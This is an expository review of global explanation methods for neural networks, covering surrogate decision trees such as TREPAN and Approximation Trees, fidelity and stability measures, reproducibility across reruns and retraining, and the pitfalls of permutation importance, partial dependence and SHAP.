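# Global Explanations of Deep Neural Networks: Their Limits and Their Reproducibility

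## Global explanations and what it means to reproduce one

A global explanation of a neural network describes how the network, or some part of it, behaves over a whole range of inputs. "This lender's network gives more weight to debt than to income" is a global explanation. "The network refused this applicant because of her savings" is a local explanation, since it concerns one output for one input. People look for both kinds because training produces only numbers, which a person can't understand by reading them. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) cites the example of AlexNet, an image classifier with 62 million of these numbers.

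Two people who explain the same network may get different accounts because one of them made a mistake, because the method involves chance, or because they asked slightly different questions. Even if they agree, the account may be wrong, since a method can return the same false account every time. To distinguish these cases, we need some terms, first for networks and then for explanations.

### Units, activations and gradients

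A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple function to each sum (commonly replacing negative sums with zero) and passes the results on. The weights are the network's parameters. They start at random values, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit the training data. A unit is either a neuron, which computes one such sum and applies the function to it, or a channel. Channels occur in image networks, and each one is a grid of values produced by applying the same weights at every position in the picture.

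A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. The activations of all the units in a layer are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit, and a direction in a layer is a direction in that space.

A gradient lists, for each input variable (such as age, income or a single pixel), how fast the output changes as that variable increases slightly and the others stay fixed. If the output is 3 × debt − 2 × income, the gradient is (3, −2) for every input. In a deep network, the gradient differs from input to input, which is one reason a local explanation may not hold for other inputs.

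Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point the same way:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Their lengths have no effect. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Researchers use it to compare directions in a layer or two sets of importance scores. It can stay close to 1 even when the order of importance changes. If one run scores age 0.50 and income 0.49, and the next run swaps the two numbers, the cosine similarity is 0.9998, although the most important variable has changed from age to income.

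### Local, global and built-in

The distinction between local and global explanations is not sharp. Zhang and colleagues place "semi-local" explanations between the two, such as those that cover a group of similar inputs. Averaging local explanations over a dataset also produces a global one.

Explaining a finished network, which researchers call post-hoc explanation, differs from building a model whose logic people can follow from the start, such as a short list of rules. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer the readable model where feasible, but note that large language models and many other modern systems have no known readable counterpart, so post-hoc methods are often the only option. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against accepting claims of built-in interpretability without checking them. Attention weights,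 which set how much a language model draws on each word of its input, were considered inherently interpretable until several studies cast doubt on this.

There are several kinds of post-hoc global explanation. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a decision tree, fitted to imitate the network's outputs. Importance scores rate each input variable by its average influence on the output over a dataset. Concept tests take a human idea such as "striped", find the direction in a layer that separates examples of it from other examples (a concept activation vector, or CAV), and check whether the output depends on that direction. Activation maximisation synthesises images that activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as sums of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature is a direction that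 researchers take to represent something. Circuit analysis looks for a subset of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. Written descriptions state what a unit or feature responds to.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides methods that examine a network's internals into those that start with a component and look for its role, and those that start with a role, such as a human concept, and look for the component that fills it.

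Research and practice favour different families of explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Concept-based work, including SAEs, made up 31% of the papers, and work on importance scores for input variables made up 18%. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 70.6% had used importance scores.

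### Everything that goes into an explanation

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, write $E(f)$ for an explanation of a model $f$, and $E(f,x)$ when it also depends on an input $x$. That is enough for describing an explanation but too little for repeating one. A fuller version is

$$e = E(f, D, h, s)$$

Here $f$ is the network and $D$ is the probe dataset, the inputs that the explainer runs through the network. These need not be the data the network trained on. The settings $h$ include the depth of a surrogate tree or the number of features in an SAE. The random seed $s$ is the number that fixes the program's random choices, such as the starting weights or which examples it samples.

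A method is deterministic if it always gives the same $e$ for the same $f$, $D$ and $h$. Fixing $s$ makes a sampling method deterministic, at least on one machine with one set of software.

An explanation is reproducible if another person who independently repeats the procedure would also obtain it. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) distinguishes this from repeatability, which requires only that one researcher get consistent results from the same procedure under identical conditions. Setting a random seed helps with repeatability, but it may not make the result reproducible for someone using a different software library, because the same seed value can put two libraries' random number generators into different internal states.

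Stability is the degree to which $e$ stays the same when something that should not matter changes. It is therefore always stability against some particular change. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, turn it into a number. They apply a small change many times, take the average distance $\Delta$ between the old explanation and the new ones, and compute

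$$\mathrm{ERI}=\frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

so that 1 means nothing moved. They keep separate scores for noise in the input, duplicated input variables, updates to the model and shifts in the data.

A global explanation depends on $D$, $h$ and $s$, and can change when any of them changes. Subhash and colleagues conclude that robustness is not an issue for global explanations, which have no single input $x$. This is correct under their definition of robustness, which covers only stability against changes in $x$.

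Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would show them that the output was right, but the highlights would be unrelated to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the network leaves something out.

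When an explanation is itself a model that imitates the network, a common measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two agree. Other tests scramble the network's weights, delete the supposedly important inputs, or retrain the network without them. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a method can pass some of these tests and fail others.

Determinism, stability and reproducibility all compare one explanation with another. Only faithfulness compares an explanation with the network.

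### Three ways to repeat an explanation

"We repeated it and got something else" can describe quite different events, depending on which argument of $E$ moved.

1. A rerun changes only $s$. The network, probe dataset and settings stay as they were, and any difference is rerun variation.
2. New probe data or settings change $D$ or $h$. The network is still the same object.
3. Retraining changes $f$. The architecture and training data may be identical, but the new weights make it a different network.

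Rerunning an explanation method can change its results considerably. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied SHAP, a method that divides the credit for one prediction among the input variables and estimates the shares by sampling. They trained a neural network on part of a dataset of 45,000 credit records and explained each of the 9,000 held-out cases five times, changing only the explainer's seed. The top-ranked variable differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. However, the distances between the raw scores stayed below a randomised benchmark almost everywhere, so someone who checked only those distances would have called the method stable. The 42.9% figure applies to explanations of single predictions and does not carry over to averages across a dataset.

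*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) is a large study of global explanations on tabular data. It found that the explanations from popular methods were frequently unstable, and less stable than the predictions they were supposed to explain. More accurate models did not have more stable explanations. The study defines stability as covering small random changes to "the data or algorithms", so its main result combines the effect of rerunning an algorithm with the effect of changing the data.

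Changing the probe data can change what an explanation method estimates, as well as the result. SHAP fills in "absent" variables with values from background records, and Hwang and colleagues stress that the choice of background is part of what the method estimates. Two analysts who use different background records may therefore get different results without either making an error. Settings raise the same difficulty. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) note in *Why do explanations fail?* that an explainer's settings heavily affect the result, though users may not understand them or even know about them.

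Retraining a model sometimes changes its explanations far more than rerunning the explainer does. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports an experiment on models of students in four online courses, which explained the same 100 students per course under five training seeds and then under five explainer seeds. Importance scores varied widely across the retrained models and much less across reruns, where two courses showed almost no variation. Hwang and colleagues made the same comparison and found that retraining generally caused more disagreement on their small datasets (392 and 988 records), while the explainer's seed caused more on the two with about 45,000. Neither source seems to dominate in general, so a study has to vary them separately to find out which matters more.

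### Stable and false

Take a network that approves a loan whenever yearly income exceeds 30,000. Its inputs are age, yearly income and monthly income, but the weights on age and monthly income are zero.

Program A ignores its input and always prints "age matters most", which is false. Anybody can reproduce this output. Its $\Delta$ is zero under any noise, new seed or new data, so the program gets a perfect score of 1 on the index above.

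Program B fits a one-question decision tree to the network's outputs and picks at random when two questions fit equally well. Some seeds give "is yearly income above 30,000?" and others give "is monthly income above 2,500?". Every real applicant's monthly income is a twelfth of their yearly income, so both trees agree with the network on every applicant in the probe dataset and have 100% fidelity. Only the yearly tree uses the same variable as the network. Fixing the seed would make Program B deterministic, but it might then always return the monthly tree. Probe data with invented applicants whose monthly and yearly incomes do not match would distinguish the two trees.

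Nobody would publish Program A, but milder versions occur. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 papers on evaluating explanations, gives the example of a concept explanation that names the same concept for every input. Hwang and colleagues measured a similar effect in SHAP, whose reruns agreed much better when they replaced randomly drawn background records with cluster centres. On the credit data with a decision tree as the model, though, 89% of those steadier explanations differed from the full-data result in their top three variables by more than a randomised benchmark, against 6% with random records. The cluster centres define a slightly different quantity, so the steadier explanations are best read as consistent estimates of that quantity rather than the intended one.

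Stability can even be evidence against faithfulness. *ExSum* (2022) considers a decision tree whose root splits on one variable at the value 3. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that variable go down different branches, which may use entirely different variables, so a correct explainer should return different explanations for them.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, argues that robust explanations should help to uncover faithful ones, because findings that recur across different interpretations are more likely to reflect the model. Checking for recurrence does help to detect wrong explanations. If two reruns give different variables as the most important one in the same network, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement between reruns is weaker evidence, since runs that share a bias will also agree.

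### The same words for different things

The original papers use these terms in other ways. Moshkovitz and colleagues found formal definitions of the goals of explanation in only 11% of the papers they classified.

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) lists "stability", "explanation continuity", "sensitivity" and "reliability" as names for one property, and "relevance", "infidelity" and "sensitivity-n" among the names for faithfulness. "Sensitivity" and "sensitivity-n" therefore refer to different properties. "Robust" usually means stable under small changes to the input, but in *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) it means that different explanation methods agree about the same model. That definition also requires different explanations for different models, so Program A would not meet it.

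"Reproducible" also has a narrow sense. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) grades reproducibility from 0% to 100% by the overlap between identical runs. This measures stability across reruns and doesn't involve a second person.

Researchers disagree about what "consistency" requires. Dembinsky and colleagues use it to mean determinism. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) also requires that two models with the same outputs receive the same explanation, and Jacovi and Goldberg note that much work on language models makes a similar assumption. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this requirement because a retrained network may reach the same outputs in a different way.

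### Who needs which property

A loan applicant first needs the explanation to be faithful. If she changes the factors it lists, the decision should change, so Subhash and colleagues want the list to contain no false positives. She also needs the explanation to be stable across reruns. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, one run lists credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the reasons for a refusal, and the next lists savings, checking account and credit history, so she cannot tell which factors to work on.

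Financial regulators want explainability for accountability, compliance and consumer trust, according to the Bank for International Settlements paper *Managing explanations* (2025). An auditor has to be able to regenerate the explanation a bank has filed, so the bank must record $f$, $D$, $h$ and $s$. Bove and colleagues warn that where explanations conflict, a dishonest firm can pick the convenient one. A deterministic method stops the firm from trying seeds until it likes the result, but the firm can still try different probe data or settings.

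Scientists who use a network to learn about proteins or galaxies care about one set of weights only as a means to that end. An explanation must be faithful to the network, but the finding should also hold on new data and, in most cases, after retraining. Subhash and colleagues suggest that these scientists may tolerate false positives, which domain knowledge can filter out, more readily than missed discoveries.

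## Decision trees and rules fitted to imitate a network

One of the oldest ways to explain a whole network is to fit a surrogate, usually a decision tree or a list of if-then rules, to its outputs without using its internals. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers on extracting rules from networks, the earliest from 1988. Some of the methods use the network's internals, deriving a rule for each unit and then combining the rules, but they assume that each unit's activation takes only a few distinct values. Most of the reviewed methods suit networks with few layers. Fitting a surrogate to the outputs has no such restriction because it doesn't use the weights.

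### Fitting the tree and scoring it

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the inputs. They can be real records, artificial ones or a mixture.
2. Run the network on them and record its outputs. The correct answers play no part, since the surrogate should reproduce the network's mistakes too.
3. Fit the surrogate. A decision tree is a branching series of questions such as "is income above 30,000?", and each path ends in an output. The fitting program picks the question that best separates the recorded outputs, divides the inputs by their answers, and repeats the search within each group.
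4. Measure fidelity on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

For a surrogate $g$, a network $f$ and test inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$,

$$\text{fidelity}(g,f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[g(x_i)=f(x_i)\right]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they differ. The number can mislead when one output is rare. If a network approves 2% of applicants, a surrogate that refuses everybody has 98% fidelity. Balanced fidelity averages the agreement rate among the approved and the agreement rate among the refused, which gives the same surrogate 50%.

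In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, the model for much later work. Ordinary tree fitting runs short of data, because every question divides the records and the lowest questions rest on a handful of them. A trained network can label any number of new inputs, so TREPAN generates extra ones at each branch until it has at least 1,000 inputs to choose a question from. It draws each variable separately, from that variable's own distribution in the training data, and keeps to values that fit the answers leading to the branch. To decide which branch to extend next, it scores each one by

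$$\text{reach}\times(1-\text{fidelity})$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive there. A branch with 40% of the inputs and 90% fidelity scores 0.04, so it comes before a branch with 5% of the inputs and 50% fidelity, which scores 0.025.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer of 40 units, and limited the trees to 15 questions. Fidelity on held-out examples ranged from 85.7% on DNA promoter sequences to 95.9% on congressional voting records. The trees were 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points less accurate than the networks, but more accurate than trees that a standard algorithm fitted directly to the data.

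### What full fidelity leaves open

The earlier trees on yearly and monthly income both had full fidelity, though only one used the network's variable. When two variables are linked in the data, two different networks can also be indistinguishable. Suppose a lender has records from two postcodes, North and South, and every applicant in North earns more than 30,000 while every applicant in South earns less. One network looks only at income and approves anyone who earns more than 30,000, while another looks only at postcode and approves anyone from North. The two networks give identical outputs on the lender's records.

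A program that fits a tree to those records therefore receives exactly the same material from either network. With the same seed it must return the same tree, with 100% fidelity to both networks, although one of them ignores the tree's variable. Invented applicants again separate the two possible trees:

| Applicant | In the data? | Income network | Income tree | Postcode tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
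| North, 45,000 | yes | approve | approve | approve |
| South, 20,000 | yes | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| South, 45,000 | no | approve | approve | refuse |
| North, 20,000 | no | refuse | refuse | approve |

TREPAN happens to break this tie because it draws each variable separately. If half the applicants live in each postcode, about half the artificial applicants will have an income that doesn't match their postcode, and the postcode tree's fidelity to the income network on them drops to about 50%. However, some artificial inputs could never occur in reality, and a small tree may use its few splits to fit them. Craven and Shavlik measured their published fidelity on real test examples, where a tie like this one would remain.

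Something like the postcode problem arose in a public dispute over COMPAS. This proprietary score, widely used in US bail and parole decisions, predicts whether a person will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores. Race had weight in the model even with age and criminal history included, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin (2018) replies in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. The linear model can't settle the matter, because the weight on race could reflect whatever part of the effect of age and criminal history a straight line failed to fit.

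### Matching inside the data, diverging outside it

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested how often simplified models of small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, go wrong on new kinds of input. They replaced one part of a network with a simpler version, rather than fitting a tree, and then compared the outputs. Researchers often make such replacements to see what a part computes.

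The first task was to close brackets correctly in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To predict the next bracket, the network has to find the most recent one still open, which it does by comparing lists of numbers attached to each position. Friedman and colleagues compressed those lists to as few as four dimensions. On new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, the compressed network made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the compressed network's predictions differed considerably, so someone who studied only the compressed network would underestimate the original.

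A simplified network can also misrepresent the original by performing better than it does. When Friedman and colleagues made the network attend to a single earlier position instead of several, the simplified network matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

They traced part of the gap to information lost in compression. The compressed lists still recorded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which is enough for easy strings, but lost finer distinctions that the original used for hard ones. A second experiment used networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, and the difference was largest where the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one component cut agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in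 the other languages. However, no gap appeared on Java code that was more deeply nested than the training code.

These networks were small, and each simplification changed only one component. A surrogate tree shares only its outputs on the chosen inputs with the network, so there is even less reason to expect the two to agree on other inputs.

### Rudin's objection and what can be said for approximations

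Rudin argues that surrogate explanations "must be wrong," because a surrogate that matched the original model everywhere could replace it. A surrogate with 90% fidelity disagrees with the network on one input in ten, and a person who doesn't know whether their case is one of those inputs can trust neither the explanation nor the network. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends using a readable model from the start. One of her examples is a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes and predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS.

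A surrogate that matches the network on 90% of cases does get the other tenth wrong, but those errors can be found. Anyone who can run the network can run both models on a given case and check whether they agree. An analyst can also report fidelity for each branch, so that readers know which parts of a tree to discount. A surrogate that is wrong in places may still show that approvals generally rise with income, so an auditor knows what to test directly. Rudin accepts this use, but would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" and keep the word "explanation" for accounts of what the model computes.

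Rudin's objection about COMPAS, that a surrogate may rely on different variables from the model, is harder to answer. Converting a network exactly into linear pieces or a tree avoids both problems, but the result is usually far too large to read.

Another response is to train the network differently. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) call distilling an ordinary network into something simple "somewhat ill-posed", since nothing in its training favoured simplicity. They add a training penalty that grows with the number of steps a person would need to follow in a tree that imitates the network. Where using one small tree would lose too much accuracy, they use a separate small tree for each of several regions, such as surgical and non-surgical patients. The surrogate then fits better, but it explains only the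 newly trained network, not one already in use.

### Why the tree changes from run to run

Even with the network fixed, fitting a tree twice to different artificial inputs can give two different trees. The cause is the greedy way in which programs build them: each question is the best available at that moment, and the program never revises it. A common score for a question is the Gini index. For a group of inputs in which a share $p_i$ has output $i$, it is

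$$1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

which is 0 when all outputs in the group are the same and 0.5 when two outputs are equally common. The program averages the index over the two groups a question creates, weighted by size, and takes the question with the lowest average.

When two questions score almost equally well, chance differences in the sample decide which one the tree uses. Later questions then have to divide different groups, so two trees may end up with little in common. The review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues lists "consistency" among the standard measures of extracted rules, but defines it by whether the rules' predictions agree when the network is retrained. By that definition, two differently built trees with the same predictions would count as consistent.

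Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, make use of the fact that artificial inputs are very easy to generate. At each branch, their program generates a batch of inputs, finds the question that scores best on it, and estimates the probability that a different question would score best on a fresh batch. If that probability is too high, the program generates more inputs and tries again.

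Suppose the leading question beats a rival by a gap $\hat\Delta$ in the Gini index, measured on $n$ inputs, and the variance of that gap is $v/n$. A second batch would have its own sampling error, so its gap differs from the first by noise with variance $2v/n$. The probability of a reversal falls below a tolerance $\alpha$ when

$$n>\frac{2z_\alpha^2\,v}{\hat\Delta^2}$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$ (1.645 for 5%). With $v=0.09$ and a gap of 0.01, about 4,900 inputs are enough. With a gap of 0.001 the figure is about 487,000. There are usually many rivals, so the program adds up the reversal probabilities for all of them and compares the total with $\alpha$. It also needs a ceiling, because two questions may be too close to separate in any reasonable time. At the ceiling it takes the current leader.

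Zhou, Zhou and Hooker imitated random forests rather than neural networks. A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees. For each of eight datasets, they trained one forest and fitted 100 trees to it, with a tolerance of 10% and a limit of 500,000 inputs per question. For comparison, they fitted another 100 trees using a fixed batch nine times the size of the training data. They counted two trees as the same only if every question matched, including its threshold.

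| Dataset | Different trees, fixed batch | Different trees, Approximation Trees | Runs giving the commonest tree, Approximation Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Climate model failures | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Heart-rate traces of fetuses | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
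| Car ratings | 70 | 41 | 13 |

The results for the fixed batches are more worrying, because these batches are larger than those in the earlier studies they were modelled on. On the depression data, 100 runs with fixed batches gave 100 different trees. Different explanations of one model can still have much the same fidelity. In the tests on data with two possible outputs, the fixed-batch trees agreed with the forest about as often as the stabilised ones, over 80% of the time in both cases.

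The low figures at the bottom of the table are not very surprising, because the tolerance applies to each question and a tree of this depth can contain 31 of them. If each question had a 95% chance of recurring, independently of the others, a tree with all 31 would recur in only $0.95^{31}\approx 20\%$ of runs.

If the income and postcode questions are exactly tied, adding more inputs will not separate them. Whether they are tied depends on how the analyst makes the artificial data. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker add slight noise to real records and, in these experiments, move a categorical value to a neighbouring category with probability one in seven. In the lending example, about a seventh of the artificial applicants would then have the wrong postcode for their income, and the tree for the income network would use the income question. A different method could leave the tie in place, so other people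 can reproduce the tree only if they make the artificial data in the same way.

*Approximation Trees* also acknowledges a larger limit. Its tests control the variation that comes from the artificial data, but not the variation that comes from the forest's own training data. If the forest had learned from a different sample of patients or cars, it would have been different, and its tree might have been too.

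### From single questions to whole surrogates

The test relies on the Gini index, so it works only for trees built one question at a time. In 2021, Hooker and other co-authors adapted the idea to LIME, a local method that fits a linear model around one input. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) then made it independent of how the surrogate is built.

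Their program first produces many candidate surrogates, for example 100 trees fitted to 100 artificial datasets. It groups the trees that split on the same variables in the same places, keeps the tree from each group that imitates the network best, and tests whether the best tree overall would rank first again on fresh inputs. The formula above gives the number of inputs, with the gap in average imitation error replacing the gap in the Gini index. The same procedure works for ordered rule lists and short mathematical formulas.

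They ran it 100 times on each of two medical datasets, again with a forest as the original model and with trees of depth three. The most common tree's share of runs rose from 44% to 100% on mammography data, and from 11% to 94% on measurements of breast-cancer cells. Some of the earlier disagreement on mammography was trivial, because the second most common tree differed from the first only in the age band used in its last question. But the third, which appeared in 18% of runs, began with a different question.

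On the mammography data, 94% of the stabilised runs produced the same rule list. Only 19% of the unstabilised runs produced that list, and two other lists were more common. An analyst who ran the unstabilised procedure many times and took the most frequent list would therefore have chosen a different one.

Zhou, Xu and Hooker also reran the 2018 method under their own settings. On the breast-cancer data, the most common tree appeared in 14% of runs, compared with 69 out of 100 runs in the original paper, even though the new trees were shallower and the comparison ignored thresholds. They suspect that testing one question after another controls the overall error poorly. The rerun also capped inputs at 100,000 instead of 500,000 and generated artificial records differently. The two figures are therefore not a clean comparison, but they do show how much the method's measured stability depends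 on its settings.

The newer method's main limitation is tree depth. At depth seven on the breast-cancer data it added no stability, because so many trees imitate the forest almost equally well that telling them apart would take more inputs than is feasible. A tree small enough to stabilise may be too small to imitate a complicated model closely. The effect of retraining the original model has not been measured here either. Zhou, Xu and Hooker mention refitting it on resampled data as a brute-force remedy, but warn that this may take too much computation and misstate the uncertainty.

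### Scorecards for vision transformers

Decision trees suit tables with named variables, but a single pixel of a photograph means little, so a surrogate for an image network needs other inputs. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) takes them from the internal activations of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. It explains one class at a time, such as "school bus". The method sorts small regions of each image into groups according to the transformer's activations there, and learns the groups so that their positions and sizes predict whether the transformer will classify the image as a school bus. A scorecard then replaces the learned predictor. It adds a few points for each group that covers enough of the image, and predicts "school bus" if the total is high enough. One bus scored 14 points, where 5 were needed, from groups that look to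 a person like roof signs, windows, yellow panels and wheels, while an ambulance scored 2 for its wheels.

The scorecards had a balanced fidelity of 98.4% over 20 randomly chosen classes, but most of the test images that the transformer rejected were easy, because they came from all over the dataset. The scorecards agreed with the transformer on 62% of rejected images from the five most similar classes, and on only 16% for beagles. Edited images were even harder. The learned predictor's decision changed in only 2–4% of the cases where Tredowicz and colleagues changed the transformer's decision by replacing the pixels of a group.

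They also asked people to predict the transformer's answers with a scorecard in front of them. Participants were right on 60.4% of photographs overall. Where the scorecard and the transformer disagreed, they were right on only 30% because they followed the scorecard, a small-scale example of the harm Rudin had in mind.

To measure how much results varied between runs, Tredowicz and colleagues repeated the fitting for the beagle and school-bus classes with three random seeds. They compared the regions that counted in favour of the class, dividing the area that two runs shared by the area that either run covered. The average was 0.75 for school buses and 0.55 for beagles, compared with about 0.16 for regions from unrelated images. The three school-bus runs also divided the evidence in nearly the same way, into roof, windows, lower body and wheels. The beagle runs differed more in their groups.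 One had a group for the muzzle that another lacked, and the third had its own group that included specks of grass. The balanced fidelities of the three beagle runs were 99.39%, 99.52% and 98.82%, a spread smaller than the effect of misjudging a single beagle photograph in the test set.

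## Input importance and effect curves averaged over a dataset

Some methods change the network's inputs and summarise the effect of each input variable in one number or one curve, rather than replacing the network with a surrogate model that people can read. Three widely used summaries are permutation importance, partial dependence curves and the mean absolute SHAP value.

### How to compute the three summaries

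Permutation importance is the rise in the network's error when an analyst shuffles one variable's values among the records. For $N$ records $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$ and an error measure $L$, such as squared error, the importance of variable $j$ is

$$\mathrm{PI}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[L\big(y_i,f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big)-L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)\right]$$

where $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is record $i$ with its value of variable $j$ taken from a randomly chosen record.

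A partial dependence curve shows the average output as one variable changes. The analyst sets that variable to the same value $v$ in every record, leaves the other variables alone, and averages the outputs:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(x_i^{v,j})$$

Repeating this for many values of $v$ gives the curve. Skipping the averaging gives a separate curve for each record, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve.

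SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players. The players here are the $d$ input variables, and the winnings are the difference between the output for one input $x$ and the average output. For a subset $S$ of the variables, let $v(S)$ be the average output when the variables in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the others take values from background records. The SHAP value of variable $j$ is the average change in $v$ when $j$ joins the subset, over all the orders in which the variables could join:

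$$\phi_j(x)=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\right]$$

Each SHAP value explains one output. Averaging $|\phi_j(x)|$ over many inputs gives the global score.

### Opposite effects that cancel

Suppose $f=x_1x_2$, where each variable is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The two variables together determine the output completely. Setting $x_1$ to +1 in every record turns the output into $x_2$, and setting it to −1 turns the output into $-x_2$. Both average 0, so the partial dependence curve for $x_1$ is flat, and by symmetry so is the curve for $x_2$. A network that ignored its inputs would also produce two flat curves. The ICE curves for $x_1$, however, rise from −1 to +1 for records with $x_2=+1$ and fall from +1 to −1 for the rest.

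Both importance scores are nonzero for each variable. Shuffling $x_1$ changes its sign in about half the records, and each change adds a squared error of 4, so its permutation importance is 2. The SHAP value of each variable is $x_1x_2/2$, so its SHAP importance, the mean absolute value, is 0.5. The signed values average 0. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) defines global SHAP as the signed average, so two analysts who both report "global SHAP" may have computed different things.

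Neither score shows how the network uses a variable. The function $(x_1+x_2)/2$ also has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.5 for each variable, but raising $x_1$ always raises its output.

### Shuffling creates records the network never saw

If a dataset records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column to measure its importance produces records of pregnant men. The network was not trained on any such records, so nothing constrained its outputs for them, yet those outputs count towards the importance score. The example is from *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), published in a journal as *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021). Partial dependence has the same problem because it also sets one variable without regard to the others.

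Hooker and Mentch trained random forests and small neural networks on 50 simulated datasets. Each dataset had 2,000 records and ten variables, and the target was a weighted sum of the variables plus a little noise. When the variables were independent, permutation importance ranked them in order of weight. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for both kinds of model ranked these two above three other variables with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. The correlation did not change the ranking for a linear model.

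Hooker and Mentch used a simpler simulation to show the cause in networks. The target depended only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ was strongly correlated with $x_1$. They trained 100 networks and compared their outputs across the whole range of both variables. The outputs differed much more in the regions without data, where shuffling puts many of the records. The importance of $x_2$ therefore depends partly on how a particular network happens to behave in those regions.

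The size of the effect varies. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, reran the ten-variable simulation with different software, and only the random forest's scores exaggerated the importance of the correlated pair. Their networks explained about 99% of the variance in the target, and the pair's scores were roughly the same as without correlation. A network that has learned a simple function this well may extrapolate it correctly, but an analyst with real data usually can't check whether it does.

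### Conditional alternatives and their costs

One remedy is conditional permutation, which draws new values for a variable only from those that fit the rest of the record. Another is to retrain the network without the variable, or with its values shuffled, and see how much worse it predicts. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, these methods ranked the variables the same way. But retraining takes more computation, and the comparison involves a second network as well as the one in use. Conditional permutation needs a model of how each variable depends on all the others, which is rarely known outside a simulation.

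A variable's conditional score measures only the information that the other variables lack. In the ten-variable simulation, the correct conditional score for $x_1$ therefore falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with $x_2$ rises from 0 to 0.9, although its weight in the target is still 1.

The earlier loan network, which used yearly income and ignored monthly income, is an extreme case. Each income determines the other, so conditional permutation can't change either one, and both score zero. Ordinary permutation correctly gives monthly income a score of zero and yearly income a positive score, but only because it creates applicants whose two incomes don't match. Ordinary permutation is therefore better for finding which variables a network uses, and conditional permutation is better for finding which ones add information on realistic inputs.

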